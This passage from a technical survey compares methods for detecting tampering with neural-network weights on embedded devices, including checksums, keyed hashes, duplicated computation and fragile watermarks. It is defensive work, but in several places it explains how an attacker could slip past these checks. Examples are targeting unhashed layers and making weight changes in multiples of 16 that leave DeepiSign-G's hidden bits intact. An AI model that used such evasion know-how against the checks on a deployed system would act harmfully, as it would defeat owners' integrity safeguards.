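According to the paper's abstract, ResNet-18 recovers to above 69% accuracy, but none of the results in the paper's tables is that high. A device that needs full accuracy still has to reload the model.

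On average, RADAR detected 9.6 of the ten flips in ResNet-18. The missed flips matter for recovery but hardly for the alarm, which needs only one mismatch. When Li and colleagues flipped ten random top bits in a layer of 512 weights, the whole attack went undetected about once in 100,000 trials with groups of 32, and once in a million with groups of 16. A rough calculation gives similar rates. To escape detection, the flips have to form five pairs that cancel. There are 9·7·5·3·1 = 945 ways to pair ten flips. With groups of 32, the layer has 16 groups, so the two flips in a pair fall into the same group with probability 1/16, and they then cancel with probability 1/2. The chance of escape is therefore about 945/32⁵, or 3 in 100,000. With groups of 16, the layer has 32 groups and the chance is about 9 in 10 million.

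Li and colleagues simulated RADAR on eight Cortex-M4F cores with caches, running at 1 GHz. With interleaving, it lengthened inference by 5.27% for ResNet-20 and 1.83% for ResNet-18. The abstract's figure of under 1% excludes interleaving. RADAR added 60 ms to ResNet-18's 3.3-second inference. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard checksum for transmission errors, would have added 317 ms and needed 36.4 KB of reference values instead of 5.6 KB.

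These percentages don't apply directly to the camera. RADAR reads each weight once, so the time it takes depends on the number of weights, while the time an inference takes also depends on how often the network reuses them. The simulated check took about 5 ns per weight for ResNet-18 with groups of 512, and 13 ns for ResNet-20 with groups of 8. For the camera's 512 KB of weights, that comes to 3 to 7 ms at 1 GHz, or 11 to 27 ms at a more realistic 250 MHz. The camera has 20 ms to spare per frame, so the check would probably fit with large groups but might not with small ones.

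RADAR's sums also cover only the 8-bit weights. A designer who uses RADAR today should check the 32-bit biases separately, since CoarseHammer targets them.

### Hashes of selected layers

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) saves time by skipping most layers. It ranks the layers by how much damage an attacker could do in each and hashes only the highest-ranked ones.

The ranking uses the loss L, the measure of error that training tries to minimise. A top-bit flip usually reverses a weight's sign, so Javaheripi and Koushanfar ask how much the loss would change if a weight p became −p. The weight moves by −2p, and to first order the loss changes by −2p·∂L/∂p. They therefore score each weight by

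S(p) ∝ (p · ∂L/∂p)²,

which the owner can compute for all weights in one backward pass through the network. A layer's score is the average of its five highest weight scores, because the attack rarely hit the same layer more than about five times.

For each chosen layer, the owner computes an 8-bit Pearson hash. This needs a table T that holds the numbers 0 to 255 in random order, each exactly once. The hash of the weights x₁ to x_N is

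h(x₁, …, x_N) = T(h(x₁, …, x_N₋₁) ⊕ x_N),

where ⊕ is XOR, which compares two binary numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The device keeps a running value, XORs it with the next weight, looks up the result in the table, and takes the entry it finds as the new running value.

The order in which the weights enter the hash is secret. For instance, the owner might go through a layer's output channels first and its rows afterwards. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and may even know the table, but can't work out the correct hash without the order.

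#### A hash by hand

A smaller version with 3-bit weights shows how this works. Let the table be

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

and let the running value start at 0. The approved weights are 5, 2 and 4.

| Weights | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 4 | T(0⊕5) = T(5) = 1 | T(1⊕2) = T(3) = 5 | T(5⊕4) = T(1) = **6** |
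| 1, 2, 4 | T(0⊕1) = T(1) = 6 | T(6⊕2) = T(4) = 7 | T(7⊕4) = T(3) = **5** |
| 1, 2, 6 | T(0⊕1) = T(1) = 6 | T(6⊕2) = T(4) = 7 | T(7⊕6) = T(1) = **6** |

The reference value is 6. In the second row, one flipped bit has turned the 5 into a 1, and the hash is 5, so the device raises an alarm. In the third row, another flip has turned the 4 into a 6. The hash is 6 again, so the device raises no alarm.

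The check always detects a single altered weight. XOR with a fixed number maps different values to different results, and so does a lookup in T, because every entry occurs only once. So once the running value is wrong, it stays wrong through the remaining unaltered weights.

A second altered weight can cancel the difference, but only if it takes one particular value. In the example, only a third weight of 6 would have restored the hash. If two 8-bit weights are altered at random, the chance of a match is 1/255, because the required value can't be the original one. The chance approaches 1/256 as more weights change. Javaheripi and Koushanfar use 1/256, or about 0.4%, whenever more than one weight is altered. They measured the same rate after altering between 2 and 16 values in a stream of 1,000.

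Repeating the check at every inference won't catch an alteration that the first check missed, because the same altered weights always give the same hash. The alteration stays undetected until the owner changes the table or the order. If somebody made the same multi-weight change to one layer on 10,000 devices, each with its own secret order, about 39 would never report it. Storing two hashes with independent tables would lower the chance of a miss to about 1 in 65,000.

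The lower bound on the probability of detection should be 1 − (1/256)^l, where l is the number of layers in which the attacker alters more than one weight. This is 99.6% for one such layer and 99.998% for two. The paper instead gives the bound as (1/256)^l, which is the chance of a miss. Even the corrected bound holds only if the device hashes the altered layers, since an attack confined to layers it does not hash always goes undetected.

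#### Results on a Jetson board

Javaheripi and Koushanfar tested HASHTAG on a Jetson TX2, with just enough hashed layers to detect every attack.

| Model | Layers hashed | Inference on the GPU | Hashing | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 1 of 11 | 110.7 ms | 0.1 ms | 257 bytes |
| ResNet20 | 2 of 20 | 59.4 ms | 0.1 ms | 514 bytes |
| AlexNet | 1 of 8 | 240.7 ms | 1.3 ms | 257 bytes |
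| ResNet18 | 2 of 21 | 198.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 514 bytes |
| ResNet34 | 3 of 37 | 229.7 ms | 1.8 ms | 771 bytes |
| MobileNetV2 | 5 of 53 | 182.2 ms | 0.1 ms | 1,285 bytes |

Hashing always took less than 1% of the inference time and less than 1.3 KB of storage, and it never raised a false alarm. The perfect detection rate deserves less weight. With 50 attacks per model, the true miss rate could be up to about 6% at 95% confidence. More importantly, the attack was not adapted to the check, although the paper's threat model allows the attacker to know which layers the device hashes. The experiment shows that the ranking predicts where the 2019 attack strikes, but an attacker can use the same ranking to avoid the hashed layers.

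The paper also reports that HASHTAG's check is at least 175 times as fast as RADAR's when each is measured as a fraction of inference time. But HASHTAG read only seven or eight layers in that comparison, while RADAR reads them all. The inference times also differ. ResNet18 took 20.9 seconds per inference on the Jetson's processor and 3.3 seconds in RADAR's simulation, so a check that took the same time on both would take up about a sixth as large a fraction of inference time on the Jetson.

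By the three timing questions, HASHTAG falls between synchronous and asynchronous checks. It reads stored weights, which doesn't require an inference, but a query to the model triggers it. The board computes the hash in parallel with the inference, so hashing doesn't pause the service. Whether the device releases an output before the check finishes depends on the application. Hashing takes so much less time than inference that the device could hold each output until the hashes match with almost no added delay, although weights could still change between hashing and use. If the device releases outputs without waiting for a match, HASHTAG differs from an asynchronous check only in that a query triggers it.

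A single-core microcontroller can't run the hash and the inference in parallel, so hashing takes time from the inference. At the assumed 10 MB per second, the camera could hash about 200 KB of its 512 KB in the 20 ms between frames. *AccHashtag* (Javaheripi, Chang and Koushanfar, 2022) removes this limit with a dedicated circuit on an FPGA, a chip whose logic a designer can configure after manufacture. The circuit computes the hashes while the network runs, so hashing takes no processor time, though the circuit still has to read the weights.

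### Checks on the computation

A check on the weights doesn't detect multiplication errors. Engineers have long protected matrix arithmetic with algorithm-based fault tolerance, which computes the same sum in two ways and compares the results. Suppose a layer has the weight rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and receives the input (5, 6). Its outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The column sums of the weights are 4 and 6, and 4·5 + 6·6 is also 56. If a fault turns the 3 into a 7, the outputs add up to 76 instead of 56, which reveals the fault. The extra work is equivalent to computing one more output per layer.

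Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, object that such methods protect the operations but not necessarily the parameters. Whether they protect the parameters depends on where the column sums come from. If the device computes them from its current weights, an altered weight affects both sides of the comparison equally and the check still passes. If the owner recorded them from the approved model, the check covers the weights too, but it misses some changes. If the 1 and the 3 in the example both become 2, the outputs are 22 and 34, which are both wrong but still add up to 56.

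Recent work mostly tries to reduce the overhead of these checksums. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) warns that computing and comparing them may take longer than an edge device has for an inference. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) notes that they also increase memory traffic, and applies them only to selected matrix products in a language model. The circuit in *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) repeats a computation only when the errors are large or frequent enough to affect the task. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) uses one checksum for a whole attention layer, the part of a transformer that relates the pieces of its input to each other. Its circuit adds 5.3% to the chip area and less than 1.9% to the energy use.

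#### Duplicated neurons

Another approach is to compute part of the network twice. Feng, Ye and colleagues, in *Runtime Fault Injection Detection for FPGA-based DNN Execution Using Siamese Path Verification*, copy selected neurons together with their weights. A neuron and its copy receive the same inputs, so their outputs y and ỹ should be equal. Two probe neurons compute ỹ − y and y − ỹ. The method needs both because the network sets negative values to zero. If a fault changes y from 4 to 1, the first probe gives 3 and the second gives −3, which becomes 0. Further neurons with weights of 1 carry the 3 to the output, where a nonzero value indicates a fault. Connections with a weight of zero keep the probes from affecting the ordinary results, so the owner doesn't have to retrain the model.

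Feng and colleagues tested this method on an FPGA with a three-layer network for handwritten digits. Protecting 20% of the first two layers and 60% of the last took over 60% less time than duplicating the model. But the test favoured the method, because the simulated attacker altered the largest weights and the defence had used the same criterion to choose which neurons to protect. The probes also depend on fully connected layers, while most image models consist largely of convolutions.

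#### A smaller network as a second opinion

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeepDyve*, replace the exact copy with a much smaller network trained for the same task. Both networks classify every input. If they agree, the device accepts the answer. If they disagree, it runs the large network again and accepts the second answer, whatever it is. The extra computation is

(cost of the small network ÷ cost of the large one) + (share of inputs on which they disagree).

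A very small checker therefore uses more computation overall than a somewhat larger one, because it disagrees with the large network too often. In the paper's example, a checker with 1% of the large network's size and 80% accuracy adds 21% to the computation, while one with 5% of the size and 92% accuracy adds 13%. Li and colleagues also let the checker treat easily confused classes as one, which reduces repeat runs but misses faults that turn one of those classes into the other.

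They summarize their results as a 90% reduction in risk at around 10% overhead. The figures vary widely by task, as the table shows for when all errors count equally.

| Task | Extra computation | Random faults caught | Bit-flip attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 2.56% | 94.93% | 99.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 9.11% | 75.94% | 97.85% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 27.42% | 80.79% | 99.63% |
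| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | 36.84% | 82.98% | 99.98% |

An average also hides the effect on individual frames. On CIFAR-10, the two networks disagree on about 8% of inputs even when nothing is wrong. On the camera, each disagreement would trigger a second inference of 80 ms, making the frame late or losing it.

DeepDyve has a more serious limitation for integrity checking because Li and colleagues assume that a fault won't recur in the next run. That assumption is reasonable for a glitch in the supply voltage, but a weight that stays altered in memory gives the same wrong answer twice, and the device accepts it. Counting disagreements could still help the device detect the damage, since a damaged model would disagree with its checker far more often than before.

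ESupNNet uses a supervising network to check whether the main network's class scores form a normal pattern, without processing the image a second time. For example, a faulty network may give a high score to "7" together with scores that normally accompany a "5". The supervisor adds about 1% or less to the number of parameters. In tests on five models, it classified 90 to 96% of cases correctly, but it also raised false alarms on 2.6 to 12% of correct answers. The false alarm rate was highest for MobileNetV3, the smallest model, and at ten frames per second it would produce more than one false alarm every second.

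#### Watching the activations

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) adds counters to the accelerator that record statistics for each layer during inference, such as the share of zero activations. A small classifier on the chip compares these statistics with normal behaviour. The method detected up to 98% of bit-flip attacks on image models and made inference about 10% slower, or 6% in a lighter setting. Its overhead doesn't grow with the number of flips. It is slower and less certain than HASHTAG, but it checks what the network computes.

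*DOC* (Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues, 2025) combines an in-line check with queries. After each convolution, the device adds up the activations and stops if the sum is more than six standard deviations above the normal mean. This catches 98.53% of the wrong predictions, mostly because a flip in the exponent of a 32-bit floating-point weight produces enormous numbers, but only 17.22% of the distinct faults that can cause a wrong prediction. For the rest, the device checks the gap between the two highest class scores. If the gap is small, which happens for about 5.5% of inputs, it runs a set of stored test images before accepting the result.

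With five test images, DOC covers 99.62% of wrong predictions and 86.75% of dangerous faults, and adds about 28% more inferences on average. With 21 images, the fault coverage rises to 92.5%, but the device spends more time on tests than on its real work. The method is not ready for most microcontrollers because Turco and colleagues are still developing a version for quantised models.

### Checks built into the chip

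A chip designer can avoid much of the delay by giving the check its own circuits. *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* describes a chip with such circuits, which Maji, Lee and colleagues manufactured and then attacked with electromagnetic pulses. The owner first sets the lowest bit of each 8-bit weight so that the weight has an even number of 1s, which hardly affects accuracy, and then encrypts the weights in blocks of 64. The chip decrypts each block as it arrives and checks that every weight still has an even number of 1s.

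Parity alone would miss any two flips in the same weight. Encryption lets the parity check catch them because a change to the encrypted block scrambles the decrypted weights. Each of the 64 weights then has a one-half chance of passing, so the whole block passes with a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁴. An attacker without the key can't improve those odds.

The chip also uses the cipher to detect faults during the computation. A pulse strong enough to disturb the arithmetic will probably disturb the cipher circuit beside it, so the chip keeps the cipher running and checks its internal state for parity errors. Maji and colleagues tried to inject faults 100,000 times each into the weights, the inputs and the computation, and the chip detected every attempt. However, their probe was 4 mm wide, and a laser aimed only at the arithmetic might not disturb the cipher. The protection adds 5.9% to the chip's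 area and raises the energy per multiplication and addition by 37%, from 1.37 to 1.88 picojoules, which would matter in a battery-powered camera. A journal version, *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks*, extends the work to glitches in the clock signal.

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo et al., 2026) reduces the overhead of checking weights much further. Its circuit processes weights in blocks of 16 and treats the top seven bits of each weight as data. An error-correcting code produces 14 check bits from these 112 bits, which the owner combines with a secret key and hides in the lowest bits of the weights. The circuit recomputes the check bits as the weights pass from memory to the accelerator. It detects every single-bit flip, including those in the top bit, and the code's design guarantees that it also detects any two, three or four flips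 in a block. RADAR, by comparison, needs separate storage for its signatures and can miss two flips that cancel each other out.

In a design for an 8 × 8 array of multipliers, the circuit adds 0.41% to the area and 0.63% to the dynamic power, and never stalls the accelerator. These figures come from design software, not a finished chip. SANAI also includes a software decoder that restores the original high-order bits, whereas RADAR sets a group to zero. An attack with 500 bit flips reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.1%, and the decoder restored it to 94.9%.

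SANAI's figures supersede RADAR's for anyone designing a new accelerator, but nobody can add a circuit to a microcontroller already in the field, so it still depends on software sums or hashes. Even in a new chip, the SANAI circuit only raises a flag while the accelerator continues computing. The application has to read that flag before releasing the output, or an unverified result can leave the device.

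## The case for checking stored weights on a separate schedule

A software check inside every inference repeats the same work, although the weights stay the same between frames unless something alters them. Hashing all the weights for each of the camera's 864,000 daily frames would take more than 12 hours of processor time a day, compared with 73 seconds a day for hashing them once a minute.

An asynchronous check can make this saving because inference reads the weights without changing them, so a second task can read them at any time. The drawback is an exposure window between passes.

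### Read access and a trusted reference

The task that reads the weights needs white-box access, which is easy to arrange on the camera because a program on the chip can normally read the chip's flash.

The check also needs a reference value that an intruder can't change, because an intruder who can overwrite both the weights and their hash can make the two match. One solution is to keep the hash in a part of the flash that the chip locks against writing. Another is a digital signature. The owner signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the office, and the device verifies the signature with the matching public key. The public key doesn't have to be secret, but the device has to keep it in memory that nobody can overwrite.

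On a larger board the check has to read the copy in DRAM, as Horvath and colleagues recommend. They consider error-correcting memory insufficient because the usual code corrects one wrong bit and detects two, but a concentrated pulse often flips a cluster of bits.

Gao, Yin and colleagues (2023) object in *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* that a standard hash needs adjusting for each software framework. This is a nuisance for a vendor who supplies many platforms, since each can hold the same weights in memory in a different order or format. It matters less on a device with one fixed runtime, where the owner can load the model on a trusted unit and record the reference hash from that unit's memory.

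### A signature check when the model loads

The simplest method begins with a single check at start-up. The device hashes the model file, verifies the owner's signature on that hash, and does not run the model if verification fails.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a similar check in a project that trained a reasoning model on machines in many places. Each machine that runs the model downloads the weights in pieces, assembles them and compares their SHA-256 hash with a reference hash from the machines that did the training. If the hashes differ, it discards the weights and tries the next version. The reference hash travels through the same relay servers as the weights, so a malicious relay could replace both unless the hash is authenticated separately, for example with a signature.

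A check at start-up misses any later change, and the camera may run for months without restarting, so the device has to repeat the check while it runs.

### A hash that can stop and resume

A 51 ms pass doesn't fit into the 20 ms between frames, so the camera has to spread it over several frames. Common hashes make this easy.

SHA-256 keeps a running value h of eight 32-bit numbers, or 32 bytes. It reads the data in chunks of 64 bytes and mixes each chunk into the running value:

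hᵢ = C(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the i-th chunk and C is a fixed scrambling function. At the end it mixes in some padding and the total length, and the last running value is the hash. Nothing else carries over from one chunk to the next. A program can stop after any chunk, save the 32 bytes and a 4-byte position, and continue later with exactly the same result. Other hashes need about as much. Ascon, a family of ciphers and hashes for small devices, has a state of 320 bits, or 40 bytes, and *SILK* builds its authentication on it.

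A test inference is much harder to interrupt than a read of the stored weights, because the next real inference would overwrite the test's intermediate results in the arena. On a small chip, this is the biggest practical advantage of reading the weights over querying the model.

The camera can vary how much it hashes between frames. Hashing 4 KB each time takes 0.4 ms per frame and completes a pass in 128 frames, or about 13 seconds, while hashing for 17 ms per frame completes a pass in three frames. The hash state saved between frames also needs protection, since an intruder who knows the approved weights could compute the correct running value and write it into the state after the altered weights have been hashed.

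#### One hash per block

A single running hash can detect damage only at the end of the pass, and it doesn't show where the damage is. The owner can instead record a separate hash for each 4 KB block. The camera then gets a result after every 0.4 ms of hashing, and a mismatch identifies the damaged block. The 128 reference hashes take up 4 KB.

If the protected memory is too small for that, a hash tree reduces the requirement to 32 bytes. The owner groups the 128 block hashes into pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 64 new hashes, then repeats this until one hash is left, the root. Only the root needs protected storage. To check a block, the camera hashes it, hashes the result together with the stored hash of its neighbour, and repeats the second step at each of the seven levels up to the root. If any of these hashes is wrong, the final result won't match the root. At the assumed speed,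 the seven extra hashes take less than 0.1 ms.

### Hashing on the GPU

Hashing large models is slow enough to be a problem. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports that a CPU needs several minutes to compute the SHA-256 hash of a 100 GB model. The data also has to move between the CPU's memory and the GPU's, and someone could alter it after the check but before the GPU uses it.

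One proposal is to hash the model on the GPU itself. SHA-256 can't split one long message among thousands of computing units, because each step needs the previous result. A hash tree lets the GPU hash pieces of the model at the same time and then combine the hashes. It also lets an operator check a single layer, or recompute only the affected branches after fine-tuning changes part of the model.

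Spoczynski and Melara put the delay at under a millisecond per gigabyte. That requires reading more than a terabyte per second, which is roughly all the memory bandwidth they assume for a GPU, so the figure can hardly hold while the model is running. They also say that hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification must wait for future Intel hardware.

Embedded devices gain little from this design except its hash tree. The processor that takes several minutes to hash 100 GB would hash the 3.4 MB of weights in a quantised MobileNetV2 in about 10 ms. On a Jetson board, the processor and the GPU share DRAM, so hashing on the GPU would not save a transfer. It would also occupy circuits that inference needs.

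### Hiding the reference value in the weights

A fragile watermark lets a device check its weights without a separate list of hashes. The owner changes the weights very slightly so that a calculation with a secret key extracts a known message from them. Later, the device repeats the calculation and checks whether the message is intact. Like a hash check, this only reads the weights, so the device can do it on a separate schedule.

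The hidden message has to depend on the rest of the weights, or an attacker can change the model without affecting the watermark. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the owner sets the lowest bit of every weight to 1. An attacker can then change all the other bits and leave the watermark intact.

Most designs avoid this by using a transform, which turns a block of weights into an equally long list of coefficients. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of all the weights in the block, so changing one weight changes many coefficients. A few bits hidden in the coefficients can therefore be used to detect a change anywhere in the block.

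#### NeuNAC

*NeuNAC* (Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, 2021) presents such a watermark for safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars and surveillance. According to Gao et al. (2023), NeuNAC applies a Karhunen-Loève transform, whose weighted sums come from the statistics of sample data. A genetic algorithm then alters the lowest bits of the network's weights until the transform's coefficients contain the watermark.

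Such a search is useful because writing a bit into a coefficient and transforming back would produce weights with more digits than the memory can store, and rounding them might destroy the bit. A genetic algorithm tries many small changes to the stored bits, keeps the candidates that come closest to the desired message, varies them and repeats.

Each block carries its own part of the watermark, so a mismatch shows which block has changed. If a block holds w hidden bits and an alteration scrambles them, the probability that they still match is 1/2ʷ, or 1 in 256 for eight bits. As with HASHTAG's 8-bit hashes, repeating the check doesn't reduce this probability. Smaller blocks locate damage more precisely but have room for fewer bits, which makes the check less reliable.

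Gao and colleagues object in both their 2023 paper and their 2024 survey that NeuNAC doesn't reach 100% detection. In the 2023 paper, they also object that its watermark lowers the model's accuracy. This second objection is weaker for 32-bit models. When they tested a rival scheme that replaces the 12 lowest bits of every weight, the accuracy of a ResNet50 fell only from 73.93% to 73.62%, and that of three smaller models fell by 0.01 percentage points or less.

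#### DeepiSign

*DeepiSign* (Abuadbba, Kim and Nepal, 2021) uses a wavelet transform to hide a message in a network's weights. The simplest wavelet replaces two neighbouring weights a and b with their average, (a + b)/2, and half their difference, (a − b)/2. Repeating this step on both the averages and the differences, for five rounds in total, splits the weights into 32 sub-bands, ranging from slow trends to rapid fluctuations. DeepiSign hides about 1 KB per layer, using only sub-bands 17 to 32.

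The other half of the coefficients holds no hidden bits, so a change confined to that half leaves the message intact. With the simplest wavelet, raising both weights of a pair by the same amount changes their average but not their difference, and all the hidden bits are in the sub-bands derived from differences. An attacker who knows the method could try to make such changes unless a key also scrambles the order of the weights.

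#### DeepiSign-G

Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *DeepiSign-G*, give the unusable half of the coefficients as one reason to replace the wavelet. The other is the computation and storage it needs. Their new version uses the Walsh-Hadamard transform, in which every coefficient is a sum of all the weights in the block, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign. The owner embeds the message as follows:

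1. A secret key shuffles all the model's weights and deals them out into blocks of up to 2,048.
2. The transform turns each block into coefficients.
3. The owner multiplies each coefficient by a power of ten, 10ᵈ, and rounds it to a whole number with about five significant digits.
4. The key selects about 1% of the coefficients and, in each, one of the four lowest bits.
5. The owner writes one bit of the message into each selected position, then reverses the previous steps to get back to ordinary weights.

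The message ends with a hash of everything before it. To check the model, the device extracts the message, recomputes the hash and compares it with the extracted one, so it doesn't need a separate copy of the message.

The watermark didn't change the accuracy of the face recogniser, the traffic-sign classifier or the text classifier that Abuadbba and colleagues tested. They then altered the models and measured what share of the hidden bits came out wrong. Since random bits are wrong half the time, a 50% error rate means the message is gone.

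| Model | Alteration | Hidden bits wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser | One batch of retraining with a backdoor | 48.90% |
| Text classifier | One batch of retraining with a backdoor | 28.24% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | One batch of retraining with swapped labels | 40.56% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | All 512 weights leading to "Stop" set to zero | 4.34% |
| ResNet18 | Noise added to 0.00001% of the weights | 0.0099% |

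The check correctly failed in every case. In the face recogniser, it failed before the backdoor worked, when only 1.5% of the images with the trigger got the attacker's label.

### Changes that leave the hidden message intact

The hash inside DeepiSign-G's message covers the message and not the weights. A changed model therefore passes whenever all the hidden bits happen to stay the same. A block of four weights is enough to show when that happens. Its Walsh-Hadamard coefficients are

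c₁ = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)/2, c₂ = (w₁ − w₂ + w₃ − w₄)/2,
c₃ = (w₁ + w₂ − w₃ − w₄)/2, c₄ = (w₁ − w₂ − w₃ + w₄)/2,

and the same formulas turn coefficients back into weights. Suppose that the owner hides a 1 in the lowest bit of c₂.

| | Weights | Coefficients | Hidden bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20, 12, 6, 2 | 20, 6, 12, 2 | – |
| With the hidden 1 | 20.5, 11.5, 6.5, 1.5 | 20, 7, 12, 2 | 1 |
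| First weight raised by 2 | 22.5, 11.5, 6.5, 1.5 | 21, 8, 13, 3 | 0 |
| First weight raised by 4 | 24.5, 11.5, 6.5, 1.5 | 22, 9, 14, 4 | 1 |
| First two weights raised by 10 | 30.5, 21.5, 6.5, 1.5 | 30, 7, 22, 2 | 1 |

Raising the first weight by 2 turns the 7 into an 8, and the hidden bit changes. The check misses the alterations in the last two rows.

In the last row, the two changes cancel out in c₂. DeepiSign-G uses only about 20 of the 2,048 coefficients in a full block, so many combinations of changes leave all of those coefficients unchanged. But an attacker needs the key to find these combinations, because the key determines which weights share a block and which coefficients carry the message.

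The change by 4 is more worrying because it doesn't require the key. When a single weight changes, every coefficient in its block moves up or down by the same amount. If that amount is a multiple of 16 after scaling and rounding, the four lowest bits of every coefficient stay the same, wherever the hidden bits are. For an arbitrary change to one weight, this happens about one time in 16. The 20 hidden bits all depend on this one amount, so the miss rate is far higher than the one in a million that 20 independent bits would give.

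The experiments by Abuadbba and colleagues wouldn't have revealed a miss rate of 6%. The smallest alteration in their table changed about one of ResNet18's 11 million weights. The error rate of 0.0099% corresponds to about 11 of the 110,000 hidden bits, or roughly half of those in one block, as expected when the check works. But they report one result for this setting, and a single trial is weak evidence about a miss rate that low. The noise also had a standard deviation of 1, which is large for a trained weight.

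An attacker who knows the design could use the effect deliberately. In the paper's example of the scaling, the largest coefficients are around 0.01 and d is 7. Changing a weight by any multiple of

16 · √2048 · 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.00007

then leaves every hidden bit of a full block intact. The attacker could set a weight to within 0.00004 of any desired value, as long as the block's largest coefficient keeps its order of magnitude and the scaling stays the same. The same trick works for several weights at once, because the sum of multiples of 16 is also a multiple of 16. Only the few weights in smaller, leftover blocks would give the attacker away.

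*DIPS* (2026), from the university where NeuNAC originated, describes the same kind of flaw in an older watermark for images. The older method sums each block of 2ⁿ values and keeps only the remainder after division by 2ⁿ⁺¹, so it misses any change that adds a multiple of 2ⁿ⁺¹ to a value. DIPS computes a message authentication code, a hash that depends on a secret key, from the block's position and all its bits except the lowest. It shortens the code to n + 1 bits and hides it in the block by flipping at most two of those lowest bits.

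With DIPS, an attacker can no longer calculate a change that will go undetected. A random change still goes undetected with a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, or 1 in 128 for blocks of 64 values. The tests covered audio, images and heart recordings, but the method should also work on 8-bit weights because it flips whole bits and never produces fractions. DeepiSign-G doesn't carry over as easily, because hiding one bit in the example above moved every weight by half a unit, which an integer weight can't store.

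SILK uses this approach even in a model with 4-bit weights, hiding a 36-bit keyed check in the lowest bits of each group of 512 weights. Hiding a check changes the data it should cover, so SILK calculates each check from the upper bits of the current group and the lowest bits of the previous one. The owner hides the checks while quantising the model, so that weights quantised later can compensate for the small errors. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, rose by less than 0.4% on average. SILK is an in-line check for accelerators, but a program that reads the weights in idle time could use the hidden codes equally well.

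### What a watermark adds to a hash

Supporters of watermarks prefer them to hashes because a watermark can locate damage, help repair it, and be stored in the model itself, without a separate file.

Block hashes can locate tampering to within 4 KB, although Gao and colleagues write in their 2023 paper that a hash can neither locate tampering nor undo it. Their claim holds for a single hash of the whole model. Their own watermark locates tampering to a single weight, but the extra precision usually doesn't help the device, because flash memory usually has to be erased in blocks of several kilobytes. Locating the damaged block still saves a lot of time. On the nRF52840, rewriting 4 KB halts the processor for 42 ms, compared with more than five seconds for the whole model.

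#### Repair

Repair is where the 2023 watermark offers something that no hash can. It divides each 32-bit weight into four parts:

- The top 11 bits hold the sign, the exponent and the two most important digits of the fraction.
- One bit is adjustable and serves to recover lost accuracy.
- The next 11 bits combine the top bits of this weight with those of the previous one and the key, using XOR. (The paper gives eight bits in one place, but only 11 makes the total come to 32.)
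- The last nine bits are a checksum of the 23 before them.

If a weight is damaged, the device can recover its top 11 bits by taking the next weight in the secret order and undoing the XOR. The result is approximate, so a weight of 0.30 comes back as 0.25 if the device fills the missing bits with zeros. The next weight must also be intact. When an attacker alters 20% of the weights at random, a fifth of the damaged weights are followed by another damaged weight, so about 4% of all weights remain wrong. In the experiments, which altered only the first layer, the three larger models recovered their performance up to about this rate of alteration.

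Gao and colleagues put the chance that an altered weight passes both checks at about one in a million. The checksum contributes less to this than it seems to, because they compute it as the remainder after division by 512, which is just the last nine of the 23 bits. A flipped sign or exponent bit doesn't affect it, so only the XOR with the neighbours can detect the change. They allow for other hash functions, and a designer should use one of those instead.

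The watermark also takes up 20 of each weight's 32 bits. Before the adjustment, this lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 71.89% to 64.16% and ResNet50's from 73.93% to 58.27%. After it, both models were slightly more accurate than the originals. However, the algorithm keeps an adjustment if it improves accuracy on the test set, and the final figures appear to come from the same test set, so they are probably too favourable. The watermark does not fit in the weights of a model quantised to 8 bits.

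A device with block hashes can repair damaged weights exactly from a copy of the model. In Javaheripi and Koushanfar's method, the user removes the damaged model and reloads the weights from the source. If the camera has no connection and no room for a second copy, the owner can use a method from disk arrays and store one extra 4 KB block, the XOR of all 128 blocks. When a hash shows that one block is damaged, the XOR of the extra block and the 127 intact ones restores it bit for bit. This fails if two blocks are damaged, but it works with 8-bit weights and leaves the model unchanged. *NAPER* (2025) schedules recovery operations around inference deadlines, so repair doesn't have to stop the service.

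#### Storage and keys

Abuadbba and colleagues favor a watermark embedded in the model over a separate signature. They argue that a signature has to be stored somewhere, and if someone loses or alters it, the user can't tell whether the model is intact. Each new model also needs its own signature, and protecting them all may require certificate authorities. A watermark stays with the model and can also record who trained it and on which data.

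A signature, like a watermark, can be stored in the model file. A common type takes up 64 bytes, and the owner can sign a description of the training data along with the weights. If the signature is missing, the device rejects the model, which is inconvenient but safe. Keys are harder to manage for a watermark, because every device that checks it needs a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can alter the model and embed a new watermark. A device needs only a public key to check a signature, and an intruder can't use that key to sign an altered model.

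The watermark can also be awkward to compute on a small chip because DeepiSign-G shuffles all the weights with a random number generator. If the camera stored the shuffled order of its 524,288 weights as a list of 32-bit numbers, the list would take up 2 MB, more than the SRAM of any board in the table by Le and colleagues. A keyed formula that calculates each position when needed would avoid the list, but the device would still have to read the weights in each block from scattered locations in flash.

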